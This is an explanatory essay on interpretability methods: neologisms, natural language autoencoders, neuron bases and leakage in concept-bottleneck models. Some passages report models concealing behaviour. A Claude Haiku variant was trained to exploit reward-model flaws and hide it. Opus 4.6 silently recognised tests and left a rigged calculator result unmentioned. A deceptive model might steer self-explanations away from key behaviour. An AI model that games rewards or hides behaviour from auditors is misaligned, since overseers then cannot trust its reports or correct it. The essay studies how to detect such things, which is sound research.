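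One objection is that existing language can describe any concept if the description is long enough. Hewitt and colleagues mostly accept this, and reply that long descriptions are too cumbersome to use. This reply is weaker than the claim in their title, but it matters whenever a reader's time is limited. The physics debaters had only 250 characters per argument and couldn't define "displacement" properly.

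Another objection is that models will come to share human concepts as they improve. Hewitt and colleagues answer that a meaningless change to a prompt can still drastically alter a model's response, and that a superhuman system must contain knowledge that people lack. The second point is persuasive for Go but less so for loans, where a model may well be using something as ordinary as slang.

A new word also lets people refer to a concept without understanding it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a word is useful only if the learner can come to understand the concept.

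### The plug-in test

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, turned the proposal into an experiment on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google:

1. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary. A model represents each word as a list of numbers, and the new word started with the numbers of an unrelated word such as "accurate".
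2. They wrote questions that ended with a request for an answer of the new kind, and paired them with answers that showed the concept, such as answers one sentence long. Training adjusted only the new word's numbers and left the rest of the model alone.
3. They asked the model what the new word meant.
4. They put the model's description in the word's place and measured whether the behavior returned. They call this *plug-in evaluation*.

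Hewitt and colleagues asked a model for synonyms of a word trained on single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they then asked the model for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also shortened the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a larger Google model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such a word a *machine-only synonym*, because it has the right effect on models but looks wrong to people.

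*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* also reports that when the researchers directly asked Gemma for a single-sentence answer, the result lacked the same clipped tone. So the English label they had in mind missed part of what the new word had come to mean. This is only one example, but it supports the view well.

In the main experiment, they trained seven words on 700 questions each, with three sampled answers per question, and tested them on 100 other questions. They scored each word or description by how much of the gap it closed between the model's usual behavior and the training examples:

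share of gap closed = (new score − usual score) ÷ (score of training examples − usual score)

The training examples for single-sentence answers averaged 1.2 sentences, so "lack" closed (42.9 − 15.8) ÷ (42.9 − 1.2), or about 65 percent.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
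| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well, but they were written with help from a second model. Gemma answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the answers into one instruction. Gemma's answers often displayed the behavior as well as describing it, so Gemini could have based the instruction on the behavior displayed rather than on Gemma's description. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like".

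A description can score above 100 percent without being better than the word, because the test measures only one of the description's effects. The description for wrong answers included an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Such a reply is certainly wrong, but it may not look much like the answers in the training examples.

A description can pass while naming the wrong factor. Suppose someone trains a new word on letters that the lender's model approves because they are formal, and the writing model describes the word as "from a person with a steady job". When they use this description in place of the word, the writing model may still write formal letters, because it associates steady jobs with formal writing. The lender's model approves them, so the description passes. To find the mistake, they would have to ask for an informal letter from a person with a steady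 job.

In most of these experiments, people chose the concept by choosing the examples. The clearest exception was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer, a quality with no obvious English name. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for prompts with five examples. This shows that people can use a word to request something they cannot define, but not that they would learn what the word means.

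### Models that help to explain themselves

People usually need more than a definition to learn an unfamiliar concept. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the model act as a teacher. The model would track what the user knows, offer explanations unprompted, and adjust them over a long conversation, so that the user gradually learns how the model works.

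Kim and colleagues imagine a chess model that detects that a player understands sacrifices but has trouble with complex positions. It could introduce a concept under a new name, such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles that lead the player toward it. A lender's model that behaved like this might include writing style in its explanation even if the applicant had asked only about income. Kim and colleagues present these as ideas for research and report no experiments.

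The plan depends on a cooperative model. Kim and colleagues say that other methods may be better for high-stakes safety work, because a deceptive model could steer the conversation away from important behavior. Keeping track of the user's beliefs is risky even if the model has no intent to deceive, because a human simulator needs the same information to give people the answers they expect.

Kim and colleagues suggest making deception harder through "open-model surgery". Researchers would switch off or amplify parts of the network while the model explained what had changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during an operation. A deceptive model would then have to keep its story consistent with the effects of changes it did not choose. This resembles a counterfactual test in which researchers choose the intervention and the model describes the result in its own words.

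### Hypotheses that people have to use

*Imitative generalization* also lets the AI propose the terms, but it selects the ones people can work with best. *notes on learning the prior* credits the underlying idea to Christiano and treats it as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan.

Suppose people want to label photographs of dogs but don't know the breeds. They have some labeled photographs, in which every husky happens to be on snow, and many unlabeled ones, in which some huskies are on grass. An ordinary network might learn to label a dog "husky" when the bottom of the picture is white, which works on all the labeled photographs but fails for huskies on grass.

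Under imitative generalization, the AI searches for a hypothesis z that people can read, such as "huskies are big, fluffy and wolf-like". People judge how plausible z is, and how likely each label would be if z were true. Other models learn to imitate these judgments, so the search can cover far more hypotheses than people could rate themselves. It looks for the z with the highest value of

log P(z) + the sum of log P(y | x, z) over the labeled photographs

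where P(z) is the plausibility people give the hypothesis, x is a photograph and y is its label. People then use the winning z to label new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate their answers.

Suppose people give the wolf hypothesis a probability of 1 in 100 and the snow hypothesis 1 in 100,000. Under either hypothesis, they assign the correct label a probability of 0.9 for each of 100 photographs. Adding the natural logarithms of these probabilities gives the wolf hypothesis a score of −15.1 and the snow hypothesis −22.0, so the wolf hypothesis wins. But if snow is easier to recognize than a breed, and people using the snow hypothesis therefore assign the correct label a probability of 0.97, its score rises to −14.6 and it wins instead. Plausibility determines which hypothesis wins only when both predict the data about equally well.

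When a model is asked to predict something and explain its prediction, the explanation could be unrelated to how the model made the prediction. The scheme has an advantage here because people make the predictions from z, so z has to contain whatever they need.

That requirement also makes the scheme difficult, because some knowledge, such as how to recognize a breed by sight, is hard to put into text. An alternative is to let z be a neural network with notes on what its parts detect. But someone could label a snow detector "husky detector" without making the network any less accurate on the training photographs. To catch the wrong label, people would have to notice that the network never checks for ears or a tail.

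Imitative generalization is meant for learning about the world, and its reliance on plausibility could mislead people who used it to explain a biased model. If steady jobs and formal writing always went together, the job rule and the writing rule would predict the lender's decisions equally well. People would probably choose the job rule, because they expect lenders to care about jobs.

### From activations to text and back

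*Natural language autoencoders* describe a model's internal states without asking people for questions, examples or ratings. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed them at Anthropic and published the method in May 2026. An autoencoder consists of two models, both based on copies of the target:

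- The *verbalizer* turns an activation into text. Its prompt asks for a description and contains the activation in place of one word. It replies with a few short passages, using up to about 500 tokens.
- The *reconstructor* turns the text back into an activation. It keeps only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from, and sees nothing except the text.

The idea is that a text must contain a good deal of information about an activation if another model can rebuild the activation from it. Let h be the original activation, scaled to a length of 1, and ĥ the reconstruction. Training minimizes the reconstruction loss:

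L = average of |h − ĥ|²

The researchers report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − L ÷ (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from h̄, and reconstructions miss by 0.15 on the same measure, the fraction is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

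An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore started with summaries from another model. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features most useful to a language model for predicting what came next. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This usually brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4.

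The next stage used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that receive a high reward. The verbalizer wrote texts for a batch of activations and received a higher reward when the reconstruction was closer to the original. The reconstructor trained on the same texts to reduce its errors. Penalizing the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier behavior helped keep its texts readable. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, but their texts still contain false claims.

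The AI does not choose its words entirely freely. Its vocabulary began with summaries in which Opus 4.5 guessed about another model, using a prompt in which the researchers suggested what to look for, including grammar, genre and tone. The researchers say this introduced biases they did not study carefully. Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries as short paragraphs with topic headings, and the verbalizer kept that style throughout training.

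### What the texts added to the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used autoencoders while checking Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts entirely in English. In one such conversation, the verbalizer's texts repeatedly described the user as really a native Russian speaker. These descriptions began before the prompt mentioned vodka, the first plausible hint. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

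Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the texts mentioned the language of the reply long before the reply began, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the responses in the original language, which would teach a model to guess a user's "real" language from tiny cues. They later found training data that matched this description.

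This is the best evidence for letting the AI choose the words. Nobody had listed the user's native language as a variable, and it is hard to think of a question that would have brought it up. Asking an activation oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian would have suggested the answer. But the texts only described a state that came before the reply, so the researchers still had to examine the training data to find out why the model had learned to enter that state.

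In another case, the researchers gave the model an arithmetic problem and rigged its calculator to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The texts suggested it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and a separate method of tracing the computation supported this. References to deception appeared only at the final answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had detected the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone.

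Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the texts also contained signs that the model recognized tests. These signs appeared in 16 percent of cases in a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned a test in its answers. They appeared on 26 percent of problems in a popular programming benchmark and in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether the model believes it is being tested, but the rate mostly fell when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as expected if the signs reflect that belief.

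Anthropic also tried the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in *reward models*, which score answers during training, and to conceal this. The model had odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and an AI auditor had to find out why. Without access to the training data, auditors with an autoencoder succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent for auditors with other tools.

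The improvement is large, but even with the autoencoder, auditors failed in more than five out of six attempts. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the altered model, so its mentions of reward models may have come from its own training. The result depended on which layer the researchers chose. Texts from a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned reward models, while texts from a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive.

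### Dictionaries of features

The other auditors' tools included a *feature dictionary*, whose variables come from neither a human list nor a model's prose. A program called a *sparse autoencoder* learns a long list of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation by adding up a few of them:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Most of the numbers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are zero for any one activation. Each direction is a *feature*. People or language models name a feature afterward by looking at the texts where its number is highest.

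The same activations can have more than one good dictionary. Suppose a model represents an elephant by adding the directions for "gray", "large" and "animal". One dictionary could list those three directions, and another could have a single entry for "elephant" that points in the direction of their sum. Both rebuild the activation exactly. Training may produce the second dictionary because it rewards using as few entries as possible. But someone who wanted to know what the model would do with a pink elephant would need the first, which lists color separately.

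The text used to train a dictionary also affects what auditors can find with it. In earlier work on the model with the secret motive, auditors could succeed with a dictionary whose training text included documents about flaws in reward models, but failed when those documents were left out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' dictionary, trained only on general text, had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the motive. The audited model was the same, so the difference came from the training text people had used for the dictionary.

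The usual summary scores also do not always identify a good dictionary. Experiments on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, suggest that these scores often cannot establish whether a dictionary has captured the more complex things a trained network learned.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network has one correct explanation, given by its learned structure. They count an explanation as faithful if its steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This test would rule out an explanation that reaches the right decision through different steps. But the two elephant dictionaries produce the same activation, so the test cannot distinguish between them.

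Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn, and say that research on network internals cannot succeed unless they can. Explanations that use new words depend on a similar assumption, that people can learn what the words mean.

### The return to neurons

A network already has built-in units called *neurons*. In a language model, each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to the model's running state. Researchers largely stopped using neurons as the vocabulary for explaining models because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

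In 2026 several groups reconsidered the case against neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations using neurons can be as sparse as those using dictionary features. Cammarata went further in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers had misread the original evidence against neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence.

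Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative values as two separate sides, because they can have different jobs. In preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90 percent of these sides had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. Many that appeared to mix jobs had started with one idea and expanded to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in a row. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses are included.

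*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons were useful. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations at each step increased the studied model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent.

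That figure came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 percent increase in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, a full explanation in neurons would get much longer as models grow.

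Results also vary with the network and the text. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image model, explanations based on individual neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on directions calculated from many neurons. testingthewaters (2026) stresses in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the original purpose of this research was to anticipate unexpected behavior. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may be less reliable in the unusual situations where that behavior appears.

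Neurons can be useful in practice even if they are not the best vocabulary. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behavior in altered models. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from trying to break models down completely and was putting more effort into immediate safety problems and describing models at several levels of detail.

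Training fixes what a neuron does, but people or other models still have to name it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap show how much the name can depend on whether it is based on the neuron's inputs or its effect on the output. Earlier work usually named neurons by the inputs that activated them. Shone and Dunlap looked at what each neuron added to the model's output, and found that it contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled. One neuron was active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of a Gospel. The answers were John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron made the word "John" more likely. The existing automated description of the neuron, based on its inputs, did not mention "John".

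## Whether a human label controls what a variable carries

The neuron that made "John" more likely got its description after training, and the description missed what the neuron did. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the names before training, but a unit can still carry information other than what its name describes, which is called leakage. For example, a unit labeled "young" can separate young people from old ones almost perfectly and also carry the model's answer.

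### Scores of 0.90 and 0.91

Suppose the lender rebuilds its model as a bottleneck with one concept, whether the applicant has a steady job. The engineers train it to reproduce the old decisions, which depended only on formal writing. The first stage gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as "yes". The same thousand people apply:

| Applicants | Number | Concept score | Steady job? | Decision |
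|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job, formal writing | 450 | 0.91 | yes | approve |
| Steady job, informal writing | 50 | 0.90 | yes | reject |
| No steady job, formal writing | 50 | 0.11 | no | approve |
| No steady job, informal writing | 450 | 0.10 | no | reject |

The concept is correct for all 1,000 applicants, and no reader would care about the difference between 0.90 and 0.91. But a flexible second stage can learn to reproduce every decision by approving scores of 0.91 and 0.11 and rejecting the other two scores. If the engineers first round the scores to yes or no, the second stage can do no better than approve everyone with a steady job, which matches only 900 decisions. The other 100 therefore depended on the leaked information.

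Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose an auditor confirms that an applicant with a score of 0.90 has a steady job and changes the score to 1. The new score is correct, but the second stage was never trained on a score of 1, so its decision could go either way.

### Measuring leakage in bits

*Mutual information*, written I(A; B), is the amount by which learning A reduces uncertainty about B. It is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The lender approves half of its applicants, so there is 1 bit of uncertainty about each decision. Someone who learns whether an applicant really has a steady job still has a 10 percent chance of guessing the decision wrong. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the true concept carries 0.53 bits about the decision. The predicted score removes all the uncertainty, so it carries 1 bit.

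*Task leakage* occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about the answer than the true concept does:

I(predicted concept; answer) > I(true concept; answer)

*Inter-concept leakage* occurs when a predicted concept carries more information about another concept than its own true value does:

I(predicted concept 1; concept 2) > I(true concept 1; concept 2)

For example, knowing that someone is young makes gray hair less likely, so even a perfect "young" unit carries some information about hair. If small differences in its score also separate the few young people with gray hair from other young people, the unit carries more information about hair than it should.

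In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues turned both definitions into scores between 0 and 1. For task leakage, they take the information the predicted concept carries about the answer, subtract the information the true concept carries about it, divide by the total uncertainty about the answer, and average over the concepts. They count a negative difference as zero because it means the unit learned its concept badly. The lender's model would have a task leakage score of 0.47.

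### Training on shuffled labels

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) recounts how two groups drew attention to the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of an image influenced each concept unit and found that a unit could be accurate without relying only on features of its own concept. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that when a model passes on its concepts as continuous scores, the second stage can get information from those scores about other concepts or the answer.

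A direct test is to train a model on concept labels that contain no information about the answer. If the model relies on what its concepts mean, it should do no better than chance. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, credits this reasoning to Mahinpei and colleagues and applies it to current models. One test used small photographs from 100 classes, with 892 concepts that a language model had written and CLIP had labeled. Park shuffled the labels between photographs, keeping each photograph's set intact, then retrained every model. This preserved how common each concept was and which concepts occurred together.

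| Model | What the second stage receives | Accuracy with true labels | Accuracy with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | yes or no | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| Park's latent-class bottleneck | yes or no | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | continuous scores | 64.8% | 65.3% |

Chance accuracy is 1 percent. The two models limited to yes-or-no values could not make use of meaningless concepts. The label-free model was as accurate as before, even though its unit for fur, for example, had learned from labels that belonged to random pictures. Its accuracy therefore did not depend on the names of its concepts.

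The label-free method normally discards any unit that matches its concept poorly. Park had to switch this filter off because it would have removed every concept. A developer using the full method would therefore notice labels as bad as these. But the filter checks only how well a unit matches its concept, so it could not detect extra information in a unit that matches well, like the lender's.

When Park gave the hard bottleneck the true value of every concept, its accuracy rose from 62.0 to 75.1 percent. But correcting 50 randomly chosen concepts in the label-free model lowered its accuracy from 64.8 to 61.2 percent.

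### Equal accuracy, different contents

Developers usually check a bottleneck by measuring how often its concepts and answers are correct. Parisini and colleagues show that this reveals little about leakage. They trained pairs of models that did almost equally well on both measures, then gave each model the true value of every concept. The last column shows how much less accurate each model then was than a second stage trained on true values from the start.

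| Synthetic data set | Model | Concept accuracy | Answer accuracy | Shortfall with true concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of numbers | Concepts as probabilities | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Table of numbers | Concepts as unbounded scores | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Flat shapes | More weight on concept labels | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Flat shapes | Less weight on concept labels | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
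| 3D scenes | More weight on concept labels | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D scenes | Less weight on concept labels | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

Both models in the last pair got every concept and every answer right. When given the true concepts, one still worked perfectly, while the other lost two thirds of its accuracy. The leakage scores identified the worse model in each pair.

The correlation between task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight data sets, some of which were variants of one another. Inter-concept leakage usually predicted the shortfall less well. The correlations were lowest for photographs of skin lesions, so the scores may be less informative on medical images than on synthetic data.

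Parisini and colleagues also varied the design of the models to find out what causes leakage:

- Giving the concept labels little weight in training increases it. In one simple test, the scores for a concept ended up looking more like the answer than like the concept. More weight reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and too much weight made training fail.
- Unbounded scores leak more than probabilities, because they leave more room for extra information.
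- Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- A second stage that was too simple for the task increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons.

The last cause can arise from an effort to make models transparent. Developers often make the second stage a weighted sum because people can read the weights. If a concept matters only in combination with another, a weighted sum of the true values can't represent this. The first stage can compensate by encoding the combination in the concept scores. The weights are still easy to read, but the scores they multiply no longer mean what their names suggest.

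An incomplete list of concepts can be dangerous in medicine. Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumor grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not on the list. If the model learns to encode spread in the tumor grade score, a doctor who corrects the grade may unknowingly change the information about spread too.

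### Why one leakage score is not enough

Skirzyński and colleagues applied the same two scores to four architectures in their robot experiment, using the list of concepts that annotators would have written. They also tested each architecture with their rounding test, which rounds the model's concept outputs to yes or no.

| Architecture | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Change in accuracy with the model's own yes-or-no answers |
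|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0 points |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 points |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 points |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage scores come from a single training run. The accuracy changes cover only the robots the researchers chose to correct, whose classifications were most likely to flip.

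Until someone corrects a concept, the second stage of the energy-based model predicts a robot's type directly from the image, without using the concept scores. The scores therefore don't need to carry any extra information, which is the only reason the model looks almost free of leakage. After a correction, the model predicts from the concepts instead and loses what it was getting from the image.

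A lender could do the same by printing an accurate employment record beside a decision based on the applicant's writing. The record would contain no leaked information, but it wouldn't explain the decision. A leakage score is therefore useful only if the concepts it covers produce the decision, which an auditor has to establish from the model's design.

The plain bottleneck has the opposite discrepancy. Its concept scores contained some extra information, but rounding them to yes-or-no answers did not change accuracy. The second stage evidently didn't rely on that information for these robots. The leakage scores measure the extra information a concept carries, and the rounding test measures how much the decisions depend on it.

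The concept embedding model, which represents each concept as a list of numbers, had a high leakage score and lost accuracy in the rounding test. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90 percent of the bird concepts barely changed this design's accuracy. If most of the named concepts can be removed with so little effect, the remaining ones probably explain very little.

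Other leakage scores can mislead even for ordinary bottlenecks. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a training penalty that limits how much information passes from the input to the concepts. Models trained with the penalty had the lowest leakage on two older measures, even when the researchers removed many of the concepts. Their answers and concepts also became more accurate.

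But Parisini and colleagues tested the same two measures on hard bottlenecks, which should have almost no leakage, and both indicated a good deal of leakage. One measure also tended to fall as leakage rose. The penalty may well work, but low values on these measures are weak evidence that it does.

### The defense of leakage

A leaky model is often the more accurate one. Skirzyński and colleagues trained two bottleneck models on photographs of 25 bird species. The label-free model named 84.8 percent of the birds correctly, and the model with human labels named 39.6 percent. When they gave both models the true value of every concept, the label-free model's accuracy fell to 44.5 percent and the other's rose to 70.6 percent. These figures come from one training run and from unusually noisy human labels. Still, a user who never planned to correct concepts would choose the leaky, label-free model.

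Espinosa Zarlenga argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. A list of concepts is *complete* if the input contains no further information about the answer once the concepts are known:

I(answer; input | concepts) ≈ 0

Real lists are rarely complete. If a list of animal features leaves out scales, for example, a model restricted to that list will have trouble recognizing reptiles. It can be accurate only if the missing information reaches the second stage in some other way.

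Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if the model's internal representation splits into a part for each named concept and a remainder, and meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency:* the remainder contains all the information about the answer that the named concepts lack.
- *Localization:* what a concept contributes to the answer is in the part that changes when someone corrects the concept.

The arthritis model would fail the second condition if its side channel still raised the grade because of a bone spur after a radiologist had set the bone spur variable to zero.

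To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga penalizes the model for wrong answers when every concept has its true value. This trains the model to use corrections. Minimizing the penalty provably achieves sufficiency if localization holds.

There is no practical way to train for localization directly in most models. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it happens anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and using a corrected value is simpler than storing the same information again elsewhere. In one test, an ordinary network was not trained to predict concepts, but the true concept values sometimes replaced the outputs of 22 of its units during training. Those units came to track their assigned concepts fairly well, averaging 80.8 on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

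The main experiment used bird photographs with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. A strict bottleneck that learned its two stages separately identified the species correctly 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for a leaky model with 500 extra unlabeled units and the penalty. The two models predicted the named concepts about equally well, and the leaky model improved when someone corrected its concept predictions.

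Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five units with the largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model with the penalty shared 4.3 of them with the strict model. Two strict models from different training runs shared 4.5, and a leaky model without the penalty shared only 2.0 with the strict one. The penalty evidently made the model use the named concepts much as a strict model does.

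This is strong evidence that leakage doesn't always ruin corrections, but much weaker evidence that the leaky model explains its decisions. Most of its 26-point advantage must come from information outside the 22 concepts, because it predicts those concepts no better than the strict model does. Many small weights on the 500 unlabeled units can add up to a large effect even if none of them is in the top five.

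A lender's model could pass all the same checks and still reject people for informal writing through its unlabeled units. It could predict income, debts and employment accurately, respond sensibly when someone corrects those predictions, and give them its largest weights.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that a leaky model's explanation may be partial, but argues that a strict model with the same incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. This seems to confuse explaining the model's decision with explaining the correct answer. A strict model that lacks the concept of scales will misclassify many reptiles, and its concepts can't explain what makes an animal a reptile. They can still explain the model's answer, because the model used nothing else to reach it. An explanation of the model's answer matters more to someone disputing a rejected loan than to someone identifying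 a bird.

The defense also leaves some safety concerns unanswered. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that networks may learn shortcuts that violate fairness or fail in new settings, but treats this as a general problem with neural networks. That is reasonable in a paper about bottlenecks, but a lender may have chosen a bottleneck to keep such shortcuts out of its decisions, and benign leakage lets them back in.

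### Fixing the contents as well as the name

The evidence suggests that naming a variable does not fix what information it carries. A variable can agree perfectly with human labels and still leak other information, as the 3D scenes showed. Developers can control the contents much better by passing on only a yes or no, because a yes-or-no unit that is always right about its concept carries exactly the same information as the concept.

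How much this lowers accuracy depends on the list of concepts. In Park's main comparison, rounding lowered accuracy by 0.3 percentage points on birds with all 112 concepts and by 1.3 points on the photographs with 892 concepts. The latent-class model recovered the loss without using continuous scores. It learns which concepts tend to occur together, so a correction to one also updates the others. With only 22 bird concepts, the strict model in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiment was 26 points less accurate than the leaky one.

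Developers can estimate how much accuracy they would lose before they build the full model. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several second stages on the true concept values, from a simple weighted sum to more flexible networks. If even the flexible ones are inaccurate, the list of concepts is probably incomplete. When the researchers removed a large share of the concepts for birds and skin lesions, a second stage given the true values of the remaining concepts was only about 84 percent accurate. They advise against using a bottleneck if nobody can supply the missing concepts. A developer who still needs the accuracy can allow leakage, but should not present the named concepts as the whole explanation.

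Rounding also has a limit, because real units are sometimes wrong. Suppose the lender's "steady job" unit outputs only yes or no but tracks formal writing, as the "financial stability" score does. It matches the employment records for 900 of the 1,000 applicants, which most developers would consider good. Rounding changes nothing, because the values are already yes or no. Yet every decision depends on writing, and the unit carries 1 bit about the decision. A record of who really has a steady job would carry only 0.53 bits.

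Parisini and colleagues treat hard bottlenecks as free of leakage by construction, and their leakage scores for these models were close to zero. But a hard bottleneck can still leak when a unit's mistakes correlate with the answer, as in the lender's unit. To detect this, someone would have to rewrite an application in a different style, without changing the job it describes, and check whether the "steady job" value changes.

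## Whether rebuilding an internal state from a text shows the text is true

A unit called "steady job" can match employment records nine times out of ten and still depend entirely on formal writing. Natural language autoencoders raise the same problem with whole sentences. The reconstructor can rebuild an activation closely from the verbalizer's text even if the text describes the activation incorrectly. Anthropic encouraged readers to take close reconstruction as a sign of a correct description when it announced a method that "does speak for itself". But in the technical paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the training objective requires a text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

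### A swap that leaves the score unchanged

Suppose we have an autoencoder for the lender's model. When an application is formal, the verbalizer writes "formal writing", and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation well from that text. If the verbalizer swapped the phrases "formal writing" and "steady job" wherever it used them, and the reconstructor swapped them back before doing anything else, every reconstructed activation would be the same as before. But a person reading the texts would now conclude that the model responds to jobs.

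*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves the general case. Let V be the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and s any rule that replaces each possible text with a different one and can be undone. The altered pair's reconstruction of an activation h is

R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

which is the same as the original pair's. So no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a reader learns the truth.

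The proof does not show that training will produce such a swap. The starting summaries and the penalty for drifting from them keep the texts close to ordinary English, and the summaries seem necessary. In some of Anthropic's early runs without the summaries, the verbalizer came to write garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

A text in good English can still be wrong about what an internal state does. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, imagine a text that makes two claims about a state: that apologetic words such as "sorry" activate it, and that the model is using it to break bad news gently. The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from the first claim alone. Replacing the second claim with "the model is estimating the reader's social class" would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the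 reconstruction. An experiment on the model could distinguish the original claim from its replacement, because suppressing a state that softens bad news should make the model blunter.

### Anthropic's own checks

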